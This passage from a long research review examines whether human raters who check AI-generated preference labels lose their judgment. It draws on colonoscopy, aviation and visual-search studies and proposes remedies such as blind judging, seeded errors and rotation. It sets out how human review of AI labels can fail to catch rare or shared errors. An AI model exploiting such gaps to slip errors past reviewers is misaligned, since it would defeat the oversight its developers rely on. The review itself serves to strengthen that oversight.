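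The fall was also uneven. It was largest at the two centers with the highest starting rates, and the researchers note that an unusually good quarter tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, whatever happens in between. The rate for the five women among the endoscopists fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a drop small enough to be chance, so much of the overall fall came from the five women. In a reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents, Budzyń and two co-authors described their work as hypothesis-generating.

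### The later colonoscopy studies

In June 2026 a Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before AI, with AI and after its removal. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, a measure that needs no laboratory report.

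| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6 doctors) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7 doctors) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment, neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last phases. The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on, but they did not clearly keep the gain.

Pedersen and colleagues attribute the conflict with the Polish study to timing. The Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Both results could be right if the decline is a habit that people drop once the tool is gone. That would help a developer that needs its raters back after an AI labeler fails, since the raters would recover their judgment by working.

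Another study does not fit this explanation. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, installed AI in half the rooms at one center, so doctors there also went back and forth. Over three years, detection without AI did not decline, and it improved among doctors who had started with high rates. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of endoscopists as 53, far more than in Poland. But doctors also learn over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide a small loss.

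The Norwegian result does not rule out a loss, since the experienced doctors' confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the one in Poland. These doctors also got no measurable benefit from the AI. If they ignored it, they never came to rely on it, and the trial provides little evidence about people who do rely on such a tool.

In *Reply to Henry and East* (February 2026), Okumura's group wrote that the studies differ too much in length, participants and method to support definite conclusions. That seems right. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinicians losing skill only in the Polish study. Together, the colonoscopy results make a rapid and general loss of skill unlikely, but they do not rule out a modest decline among people who have come to depend on the boxes.

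### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Everyone in the Polish study, and every pilot in the 747 simulator, had learned the job before automation took over part of it. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result for hand flying depends on this and may not hold if airlines cut back on basic training. A rater or staff member who starts after the AI labeler is introduced may have no skill to lose.

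Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied this second situation in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They recruited 52 software engineers, mostly junior, who regularly used the programming language Python but did not know a library called Trio. The engineers had up to 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Half had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code at any time, and the other half worked without one. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

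Anthropic reports an average quiz score of 50 percent with AI and 67 percent without. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The widest gap was on debugging questions, which ask what is wrong with a piece of code and why. People without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, and the researchers think this is how they learned. Debugging is also the quiz skill closest to finding what has gone wrong with a set of labels.

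Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Twelve participants relied on it to write or repair their code. They fell into three patterns of use, with average scores of 24 to 39 percent. Seven others asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, and they averaged 65 percent, about the same as the group without AI. But participants chose their own approach, so better programmers may have been more likely to ask only about concepts.

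Larger trials had similar results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one with about a thousand high school students, in which a basic GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48 percent but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17 percent. In another trial, with 968 participants, people practiced empathic communication while the AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved substantially. People seem to learn little when the AI does a task for them, but may learn a lot when they do it themselves and the AI comments on their work.

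In a partial counterexample from medicine, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) looked back at six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI did better on quality measures in their later work. The sample is very small, but a trainee using a polyp detector still steers the camera and looks at every spot the detector marks, whereas a programmer who delegates the code may not read it.

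A developer that tests each of its raters once a year could miss this kind of loss. Suppose 30 percent of a team of practiced raters leaves each year and is replaced by newcomers. Suppose also that practiced raters are right 83 percent of the time and newcomers 75 percent, roughly the scores in the last and first waves of Google's fact-checking study. If newcomers no longer get the practice that would improve them, the team's accuracy falls from 83 to about 79 percent in two years, although no individual has become worse. The turnover rate is hypothetical, and practice may explain only part of Google's eight-point gap. Still, comparing the same people before and after is not enough on its own to establish whether a team's judgment has declined.

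### How far the evidence carries over to AI feedback

Gan and Gan distinguish three problems that can look the same to an observer. A person may not have followed the current situation, may defer to the automated aid, or may have become less competent. Only the third is skill decay, and few of these studies separate it from the other two.

| Study | Skill | Time with automation | Do people learn of their mistakes? | Main rival explanation |
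|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casner and colleagues | Navigation and diagnosis | Most of a career | Usually, and soon | No earlier scores; wandering attention |
| Haslbeck and Hoermann | Fine control of an aircraft | Varied with the pilot's fleet | Usually, and soon | Other differences between fleets |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Spotting growths | About three months | Rarely, if they miss one | Workload, patients, changed effort |
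| Pedersen and colleagues | Spotting growths | Months, then none | Rarely, if they miss one | Little reliance on the AI; learning over time |
| Shen and Tamkin | Learning a code library | Up to 35 minutes | Yes, when the code fails | None for the quiz gap, but no later test |

The Polish study applies best to spot checks. A reviewer who sees the AI's label before judging an answer is much like a doctor who sees a box around a polyp, and may get used to searching only where the AI points. Doctors seldom hear about adenomas they missed, and reviewers seldom hear about bad labels they missed, so neither would notice a decline in their own skill. One clear difference is that an endoscopist has to find something in a moving picture, while a rater has two finished answers on the page and as much time as the developer allows.

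The same study is much weaker evidence about confidence-based routing. Raters who receive only the cases the labeler doubts, without its verdict, have no machine suggestion to wait for. They lose the volume and variety of ordinary cases, and the Polish doctors lost little of either. The long-haul pilots are a closer match, although steering an aircraft has little in common with comparing essays. No one in any of these studies went from a full range of cases to only hard ones.

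The 747 pilots are probably the best comparison for supervising staff. Both groups follow a process that someone or something else carries out, and both have to work out what is wrong when the signs conflict. The pilots did badly at the specific tasks they had not practiced for a long time. After two years of reading summaries of training data, staff might well notice an odd result but misdiagnose it. But staff have far more time than pilots do, so the size of the pilots' errors is a poor guide to the size of theirs.

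The programming experiment applies most directly to new staff, who will have to learn to recognize faulty answers while AI tools are available to identify them. The experiment lasted little more than an hour, and participants took the quiz minutes after the task. Anthropic says the experiment does not settle whether the quiz scores predict longer-term skill.

The closest evidence on raters themselves is still Google's fact-checking study, but its raters were gaining practice, not losing it. Gan and Gan regard the colonoscopy findings as the closest observation of what they call verification capacity, the ability to detect an error without the automated checker. They note that none of the evidence they review establishes whether a change in practice alters later unaided detection. They propose following people over time, recording the work they still do and repeatedly testing which errors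 they can catch.

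## Can people find rare errors among mostly correct AI labels?

A reviewer whose judgment is intact can still be bad at spot checks, because nearly all the labels are right. If an AI labeler makes one mistake in 50, someone who approves every label without reading it will be correct 98 percent of the time. Psychologists therefore measure this kind of work by the hit rate, which is the share of wrong labels the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct labels the reviewer flags. Both rates are zero for someone who approves every label.

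Hit rates and false-alarm rates tend to rise and fall together as people become more or less willing to flag. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, 141 people searched for a target that was present in half of the displays in one part of the experiment and a tenth in another. When the target was rarer, the hit rate fell from 58 to 40 percent and the false-alarm rate fell from 2 to 0.4 percent.

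Signal detection theory separates willingness from ability. It measures ability, or sensitivity, as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. From those averages, d′ comes to about 2.3 with common targets and 2.4 with rare ones. The participants could recognize targets as well as before but wanted more evidence before reporting one. More practice might help a reviewer who can't recognize bad labels, but it would do less for one who recognizes them and hesitates to say so.

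### Attention over a long watch

In 1943 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. He later had people watch a pointer for two hours as it moved around a blank clock face in small, regular steps, and respond whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task* reports that their attention declined after 30 minutes. Bainbridge relied on experiments like this when she argued that people can't watch for unlikely faults.

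Psychologists still disagree about what declines during a long watch. *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the subject, describes a review from the 1970s that listed more than ten studies in which sensitivity did not decline. In some of the research, people had only become less willing to respond. But several experiments with a continuous clock found that sensitivity fell.

The clock test is a poor model of label review because Mackworth's signal lasted only a moment, so anyone who looked away missed it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that medical screening differs from vigilance experiments in this way, since an image stays up until the reader moves on. Two answers to a prompt also stay on the page, so the reviewer can reread them or take a break. Mackworth's result applies better to someone watching a live display of a training run who must react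 to a warning.

### When bad labels are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when they can search for as long as they want. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had people search displays somewhat like airport baggage scans. People missed 7 percent of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, note that studies of this effect have typically not limited search time.

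In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that people often saw the rare target but had already pressed the wrong key. They asked 20 people to look for a tool among pictures of toys, clothes and other objects. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. People without this option missed 10 percent of the tools when tools were common and 31 percent when they appeared in 2 percent of displays. People who could correct themselves missed 4 percent when tools were common and 10 percent when they were rare.

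These participants took less than three seconds per display on average. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that hasty key presses explain mistakes in radiology, where a reader spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. They also cited a radiology study that found no effect of rarity. Their doubt also applies to someone who reads two long answers before approving a label, though less to someone who has begun to skim.

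Experts doing slower work can also miss rare cases. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports an experiment by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 30 percent of cancers mixed into their normal clinical work, but 12 percent of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People became much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, but their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not reliably change. Neither professional experience nor a time limit made a significant difference. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so the average may be too high.

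People became more reluctant to report a target when they learned after each display whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept reminding them how rare targets were. Reviewers of AI labels seldom get such feedback, so the laboratory results may exaggerate how reluctant they are.

Without feedback, the effect can reverse. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories and, as one category gradually became rarer, widened it to include items they would previously have left out. If reviewers did the same, they would start to flag trivial flaws as the AI labeler improved, and the number of flags could stay constant while serious errors became less common. The meta-analysis covers visual search rather than reading, so we can't tell from it whether reviewers of text would become more or less likely to flag flaws.

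A labeler also makes many kinds of mistake, each rarer than mistakes in general. In a mobile game where players screen luggage for 78 illegal items, players were more likely to miss the rarest ones. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that they found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, point to a parallel in mammography, where one sign of cancer appears in fewer than 0.05 percent of cases.

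If 2 percent of a labeler's labels are wrong, and the errors are split evenly among 20 kinds of mistake, each kind affects one label in 1,000, which is below the cutoff for the game's rarest items. The players knew what they were looking for, but no one can give a reviewer a complete list of the ways a label can be wrong.

Inattention may explain part of the problem. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) tested 60 people with targets in 10 or 50 percent of displays, and attributes most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. A reader's mind can wander from text as easily as from a picture, even when there is no time limit.

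### Seeing the AI's answer first

Reviewers who see the AI's label before they judge may also simply accept it, which is called automation bias. Google's fact-checking raters, for example, repeated the AI's errors after reading its reasoning. In a 2010 review, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training and instructions don't prevent it.

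In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how much AI suggestions change labels. They had 410 crowd workers mark the themes in excerpts from community conversations. In the main experiment, the excerpts were about health and vaccine decisions in New York, and workers chose from 20 themes. Five people read each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups worked alone, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4.

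When people worked alone, 40 percent of GPT-4's suggested themes were chosen by a majority. When people had seen the suggestions, that share was 81 to 87 percent, whether or not the screen disclosed that they came from AI. All five people agreed on 38 percent of the suggested themes when the software highlighted them in advance, compared with 8 percent when people worked alone.

The workers weren't obviously careless. Those who saw suggestions spent no less time on each excerpt than those who didn't, and they failed no more of the questions that tested basic understanding. In the New York experiment, they also felt they understood the task better. A manager who checked only speed, attention and confidence would have seen no sign of a problem.

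The influence changed the results of the analysis. Workers without suggestions found four excerpts in which people said they based their vaccine decision on data. Workers with suggestions found 19, which moved this motive from the rarest personal motive to a tie for second most common.

The AI's help also made the AI look more accurate. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses right themes or adds wrong ones. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the labels people had made alone and 0.79 against the labels they had made with its help, although its answers were the same in both cases. A developer that shows reviewers the AI's label and counts how often they agree could overestimate the AI's accuracy in the same way.

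But the experiment only measures how much the suggestions influenced people. It can't show how many errors they missed, because these themes have no certain right answer. Some suggestions may have reminded people of a theme they had overlooked, in which case the change was an improvement.

One remedy is to have the person judge before the AI does. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a tool in which an expert reads some answers and notes what a good one must contain or avoid. An AI model then tidies the wording and checks every answer against the notes. The paper presents a prototype but doesn't test whether experts judge better with it. It also warns that people who score long answers without any support get tired, apply inconsistent standards and miss details.

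For preference comparisons, a developer can hide the AI's choice, let the reviewer pick an answer and then compare the two choices. This should also weaken the effect of rarity, because the reviewer has a real choice to make on every pair instead of searching for errors that are almost never there. The drawbacks are that the reviewer has to judge every pair in full, and that the reviewer's own mistakes show up as disagreements with the AI.

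### Telling people that the AI was unsure

A developer that uses confidence-based routing must decide what to tell people about the cases they receive. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) compared several options. The researchers showed 198 people photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti and asked whether each contained an animal. Each person judged 80 images that an AI system had deferred because it was unsure. The researchers chose the images so that the AI's guess was right for exactly half.

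| What people saw with the image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.4% |
| A notice that the AI had deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's guess | about 56.5% |
| Both the notice and the guess | about 59% |

(The last two figures follow from averages that Bondi and colleagues report.)

The notice alone raised accuracy by 3.5 points. Bondi and colleagues think people took it as a sign that the image was difficult and concentrated harder, but they did not collect the response times that might have confirmed this. Compared with showing people nothing, showing only the AI's guess raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the guess was right and lowered it by 8.7 when it was wrong. Correct guesses had less room to help because most people already agreed with them.

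The notice may help less in real use. These participants saw it on half of their images, so it set those images apart from the rest. A rater who reviews only deferred cases would see it every time and might soon ignore it.

Bondi and colleagues' system deferred 1,297 of about 150,000 test images to people. Its accuracy on the deferred and kept images implies that people would have seen only about one in seven of its mistakes. In Google's fact-checking trial, too, most errors were among the cases the AI kept.

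People can also read too much into an AI's deferral. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians decided separately whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. They judged three cases without AI and then six with it. One randomly chosen group saw all the AI's predictions, including the wrong ones. For the other group, the researchers used the known diagnoses to withhold the wrong predictions, along with a few correct ones, and showed the message "the model defers to you" instead.

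| Decisions on which the AI was wrong or deferred | No AI | Prediction shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment withheld | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions stopped clinicians from giving extra unneeded treatment. But they still withheld needed treatment more often than they had without AI, and this difference was statistically significant. Their overall accuracy fell from 62 to 55 percent, which was not a significant change. Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so the order may have contributed to these differences.

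Clinicians in the deferral group had to confirm, before continuing, that a deferral did not indicate whether the condition was present. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some still took it to mean the condition was absent, or that the predictions still on screen drew their attention to other conditions. Clinicians who had never used such a tool withheld needed treatment 13 percentage points more often than they had without AI, compared with 2 points for those who had used one. The experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so experience may not explain the difference.

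A choice between two answers is closer to Bondi and colleagues' task, because the AI either gives a verdict or doesn't. But some labelers could score an answer separately for honesty, harm and style, and defer on only one. The clinicians' results suggest that a reviewer who sees a high score for honesty and a blank beside harm may read the blank as "no harm found."

### Five hundred sampled labels

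Suppose a developer spot-checks 500 random labels, of which ten, or 2 percent, are wrong. A reviewer with a hit rate of 70 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent will flag seven of the ten wrong labels and about 25 of the 490 correct ones, so only 22 percent of the flags will mark real errors. If the labeler's error rate falls to 0.2 percent, the same reviewer will still raise about 25 false alarms, and only about 3 percent of the flags will mark real errors.

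The table compares this person with two others. The reluctant reviewer has the same sensitivity, a d′ of about 2.2, but demands more evidence before flagging. The blind reviewer chooses between the two answers without seeing the AI's choice and is right 82 percent of the time, as Google's raters were on sentences where the AI's confidence was high. Every disagreement with the AI counts as a flag, and the calculation assumes that the blind reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's.

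| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Real errors flagged, of 10 | False alarms | Flags that are real (2% wrong) | Flags that are real (0.2% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 5% | 7 | 25 | 22% | 3% |
| Reluctant | 50% | 1.5% | 5 | 7 | 40% | 6% |
| Blind | 82% | 18% | 8 | 88 | 9% | 1% |

The reluctant reviewer misses half the errors but may seem the best of the three, because staff waste the least time following up this reviewer's flags. The blind reviewer finds the most errors, but they are a small share of the disagreements that staff have to investigate. If staff investigate 96 disagreements and find that the AI was right in 88, they may start to side with the AI when they are unsure.

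Random sampling is a good way to estimate how often a labeler is wrong. If a careful expert reads 500 randomly chosen labels and finds ten errors, the true error rate is probably between 1 and 3.6 percent. That is precise enough to distinguish a good labeler from one that is wrong 10 percent of the time. The precision depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the collection size, so 500 labels are about as informative for Skywork's 26 million pairs as for 100,000.

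An imperfect reviewer makes the estimate worse. The original reviewer flags 6.3 percent of the sample, three times the true error rate. A developer that knows both of this person's rates can correct for them:

true error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.063 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05), or 2 percent. But chance variation in the number of flags produces a margin of about 3.3 points either way, so the result is compatible with no errors. Reducing the margin to 0.7 points would take about 10,000 labels. It takes less work to have an expert reread the 32 or so flagged labels and confirm the seven real errors, then divide seven by the hit rate to estimate the total number of errors. The developer still has to know the hit rate, which it can measure only with labels already known to be wrong, such as seeded errors.

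### Faults that a sample misses

A fault that affects one label in 1,000 is absent from a random sample of 500 about 61 percent of the time. The developer would need to sample about 3,000 labels for a 95 percent chance of including at least one example. Checking that many would take 120 hours at the rate Google's raters managed in their first wave, 25 sentences an hour.

The reviewer must then recognize the fault. With a 70 percent hit rate, the chance that a sample of 500 labels contains the fault and the reviewer flags it is about 30 percent. If the fault is unfamiliar and the reviewer would notice only one example in ten, the chance is about 5 percent. A single correct flag among 25 false alarms may also look like an isolated slip. Staff usually need several similar examples to see a pattern, and a sample would need about 5,000 labels to contain five examples of this fault on average.

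Such a fault can still be serious. One pair in 1,000 is 26,000 pairs in a collection the size of Skywork's, and they could all concern the same subject, such as the safe dose of one medicine. The model would then learn a consistent error about that medicine while the overall error rate stayed low. If staff already suspect a subject, they can sample it heavily. A plain random sample works best when errors are common or when the goal is to estimate their average frequency.

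Checking deliberately chosen cases can give different results from checking a random sample. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge to score whether language models treat countries evenly, and had two people score 50 pairs of answers without seeing the judge's scores. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the judge's agreement with the people was 0.69 on the randomly drawn pairs and 0.50 over all 50 pairs, which included some picked for maximal disagreement. A developer that checked only the random pairs would have learned less about where the judge was weak.

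A reviewer who makes the same mistake as the AI will not catch it, however many labels they check. In Bondi and colleagues' experiment, judging images without seeing the AI's guess was of little use on the images the AI got wrong. People who saw no guess were right on only 50.5 percent of those images, which is no better than chance, compared with 66.3 percent of the images the AI classified correctly.

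Agreement among several reviewers doesn't show that the labels are correct. Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *Modernizing Ground Truth*, warn that people labeling data for teaching software can agree almost perfectly while sharing a misconception. If they all count students as engaged only when they raise a hand, they will overlook the quiet student who is following closely, and so will an AI model trained on their labels. In preference comparisons, reviewers and an AI labeler might both favor confident answers. The reviewers would then approve the resulting errors, and the spot check would find a low error rate.

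## Can organized practice keep the skill alive, and will organizations pay for it?

Airlines faced this question before AI developers did. In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, encouraged them to have pilots fly by hand more often, in training and on ordinary flights. It had noticed more manual handling errors and reasoned, much as Bainbridge had, that constant use of automation does not reinforce manual skill. The advice was not binding, and three years later government auditors reviewed its effects.

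### Advice to fly by hand

For *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), the US Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General visited nine airlines, picked at random from 81. Two discouraged pilots from flying by hand under normal conditions. One of these allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, and its senior managers admitted that their pilots rarely or never flew in them.

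Only two of the nine airlines had analyzed how much their pilots used the autopilot. FAA officials estimated that automation was on for 90 percent of flight time, but they had no industry-wide data to check this. None of the airlines' initial simulator programs specified how long pilots had to fly by hand, so training records did not help either. One pilot who did evaluations for the FAA said most candidates "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to avoid mistakes while being graded. Pilots' own accounts are a poor substitute for data. In Gillen's study, 80 percent of the pilots said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet, but the group's average scores fell short of the FAA's standard.

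The FAA has since done more about training than about everyday flying. In 2019 it began requiring simulator training in hand-flown departures and arrivals, loss of reliable airspeed and several other maneuvers. The agency cited this rule in its reply to the audit, but the auditors answered that the agency had not explained how it knew the extra training would be enough.

For ordinary flights, the FAA still only gives advice. Its *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) encourages airlines to let pilots fly whole departures and arrivals by hand when conditions permit. Its *Flightpath Management* (2022) repeats this and adds that airlines should have a policy for restoring pilots' skills after an absence. The government proposed to survey airlines on whether they had followed the 2017 advice. The US Department of Transportation said it knew of no other way to find out, because airlines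 do not publish their policies. According to the Inspector General's *FAA Has Opportunities To Better Inform International Pilot Training for Boeing Aircraft* (2022), the FAA said it required airlines to have automation policies, but auditors found that it did not.

Both FAA documents advise airlines against quotas, such as ten hours of hand flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports the number. Nearly a decade after its first alert, the FAA apparently knew of no number with that support.

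European regulators are more cautious about practice with passengers on board. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, advises airlines in its bulletin *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) to assess carefully when pilots may practice on commercial flights. This concern hardly applies to labeling. A rater can judge a pair for practice while the AI's label stays in the training data, so a poor practice judgment does no damage.

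Another obstacle probably does carry over. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), an article in the aviation training press, describes a survey of about two dozen airlines. Respondents wrote that pilots avoid hand flying because they fear small deviations will show up in flight-data monitoring, and that less experienced pilots practice less than experienced ones. The survey is too small to show how common this is. But if practice is voluntary and monitored, the people who need it most may be the most likely to avoid it.

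### Minimum shifts for reactor operators

US nuclear regulators require reactor operators to practice. As Gan and Gan summarize the rules, a licensed operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role each quarter (56 or 60 hours, a little over a tenth of a full-time job). An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take an operating test every year and practice specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

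Airline pilots also have a binding minimum of three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. But a pilot can meet that requirement without practicing navigation or fault diagnosis, the skills that had declined most in the 747 simulator study.

There is little evidence that these rules preserve skill. They apply to every licensed operator or airline pilot, so there is no obvious comparison group. The studies linking pilots' recent practice to their performance are consistent with the idea behind the rules but can't show that a particular minimum works. Gan and Gan also cite a 2011 meta-analysis by McGaghie and colleagues, which found that medical trainees learned specific skills better through deliberate practice on simulators than through traditional clinical training. That supports organized practice in general, but it concerns learning a skill rather than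 keeping it.

Annual tests can also give a false sense of security. The 2016 audit describes a NASA study in which pilots faced abnormal events both in the scripted form common in airline training and in less predictable conditions. Their practiced skills did not necessarily carry over to the less predictable conditions. The FAA now recommends unexpected scenarios because many hand-flown exercises are so familiar that they may not measure a pilot's real skill. A yearly test for reviewers of AI labels would have the same weakness if its errors were always of the kinds described in their guidelines.

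### A quota of routine cases

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. If that suggestion was "laughable," she wrote, they must have simulator practice instead. A labeling team hardly needs a simulator, because the developer already has a large supply of routine pairs that people can judge without seeing the AI's labels.

In the earlier example, 50 raters each judge 200 hard cases after the AI labeler takes over the other 90,000. If each rater also judged 200 routine pairs unaided, the team would make 10,000 extra judgments. At Skywork's prices, these would cost between $1,000 and $7,000, compared with about $5,000 for AI labels on all 100,000 pairs. The practice could cost more than the automation, even though people would make only a fifth as many judgments as before.

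The developer also gets a spot check for this money. If it draws the 10,000 pairs at random, and the raters do as well as the blind reviewer in the earlier example, they will disagree with the AI on about 1,900 pairs, mostly because of their own mistakes. Someone with better judgment would have to settle those disagreements.

Raters may learn little from practicing on pairs that nobody settles, because they will not find out whether they were right. A developer could save money by taking part of the quota from pairs that experts have already settled and showing raters the answers afterward.

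Mitchell and colleagues list regular unaided work as a remedy, partly so that someone in an organization still understands the task well enough to oversee it, but they don't test it. Google's raters seemed to improve with practice, but nobody knows how many routine cases a rater needs. A developer that picks 200 a month would be guessing, as would an airline that picks ten hours.

Supervising staff need a different exercise, because their job is to work out what has gone wrong with a whole set of labels. Bainbridge warned that learning to recognize known faults does not prepare people for unknown ones. It is ironic, she wrote, to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. She recommended teaching general strategies and simulating rare events that the trainer knows about but the trainee does not.

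A developer could use its own past training runs for practice. It might give new staff the labels from an old run that produced an evasive or preachy model, without telling them what happened, and ask them to find the fault. The exercise would take days of highly paid staff time.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Many of the errors described so far arose because people saw the AI's answer too early. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people write down their own view first, which prevents anchoring and leaves a record that others can examine.

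This remedy has the most experimental support of these. In a 2021 experiment that Gan and Gan cite, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that designs that make people think before accepting AI advice can reduce overreliance. The experiment did not involve training feedback, but Google's raters showed the same tendency to overrely on AI.

The remedy slows people down. Bainbridge cited a 1980 study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer. Mitchell and colleagues add that early evidence suggests people may dislike systems that reduce their overreliance. Raters who can change their answers after seeing the AI's may also give careless first answers. The developer could discourage this by storing both answers and judging raters' work on the first.

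### Seeded errors

A developer can measure a reviewer's hit rate by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing a seeded error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Gan and Gan recommend using cases that are new to the reviewers and that others have independently checked. They would also count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects every label would otherwise get a perfect hit rate.

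A test with 100 wrong and 100 correct labels would take about eight hours at the pace of Google's raters. It would measure a reviewer's sensitivity, d′, with a standard error of about 0.25, by Gan and Gan's calculation. That is precise enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches half of the errors from one who catches 90 percent, but not to detect a small decline from one month to the next.

Deciding how often to plant errors is hard. If a developer hides them among ordinary work at a rate of one label in 100, a reviewer would have to check 10,000 labels to see 100 planted errors. Skywork's annotators each produced roughly 100 to 150 labels a week. At that pace, the test would take one person well over a year, although the whole team would finish 10,000 labels in about a month.

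If the developer plants errors more densely, it gets results sooner, but people, including specialists who read mammograms, find a larger share of targets when targets are common. A dense test on separate cases would therefore measure what each person can find, while sparse errors planted in daily work would measure what the team actually finds.

People often propose to keep operators alert by giving them more to notice, but Bainbridge also thought it would be a mistake to raise the computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting the system. Reviewers who mistake planted errors for the AI's own would likewise think the AI labels worse than it does. A developer could avoid this by telling reviewers in advance that some errors are planted and identifying those errors afterward. The developer would also have to remove every planted label before training.

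Seeded errors measure only how well people detect the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. Mitchell and colleagues note that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that managers may reuse the data to evaluate reviewers' performance. A reviewer who loses pay for each missed error has good reason to flag anything slightly odd, as pilots who fear the flight recorder do to leave the autopilot on.

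Neither Mitchell and colleagues nor Gan and Gan test whether planted errors make reviewers more attentive.

### Rotation and supervised return

Under rotation, people move between different tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI. Each of the 50 raters might spend one week on routed cases, the next on routine pairs without AI and the next on spot checks. This would limit fatigue and restore some of the ordinary cases that automation took away. But the developer would have to keep 50 people under contract for routed work that five could do.

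The colonoscopy studies in which doctors switched between examinations with and without AI come closest to testing rotation. Unaided detection fell in the Polish study but not in the one by Okumura's group, so alternating with unaided work does not always prevent a decline.

Supervised return is for people who have been away from the task. A rater who has not judged routine pairs for six months might begin with settled cases, then do real ones supervised by an experienced colleague. The figure for reactor operators is forty hours, which would be about 1,000 judgments at the pace of Google's raters. Labeling may need much less, because those raters seemed to improve after a few hours of work. The experienced colleague's own judgment must not have lapsed either.

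It is unclear how widely developers and labeling firms use these remedies. The public training summaries from Anthropic and OpenAI do not describe raters' work in enough detail to show whether either company uses them. Researchers sometimes hide the AI's answer when they check an AI judge, as in the *Poli-Bias* study, but an evaluation of 50 pairs is very different from a permanent program of practice.

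### Why a better checker can leave weaker reviewers

A developer might be expected to spend more on practice as AI does more of its labeling. Gan and Gan, one an economist and the other a researcher at Redwood Research, argue that a sensible organization may do the opposite. They model an organization in which people look for errors with the help of an automated checker. The argument has four steps:

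1. Evidence from different sources adds up. Gan and Gan measure evidence by the square of d′. If the sources are independent, the total is d′² = baseline + human skill + checker, where the baseline is what people without special training would notice.
2. Each addition helps less than the one before, at least in the conditions they simulate. The better the checker, the fewer errors an extra unit of human skill will catch while the checker is working.
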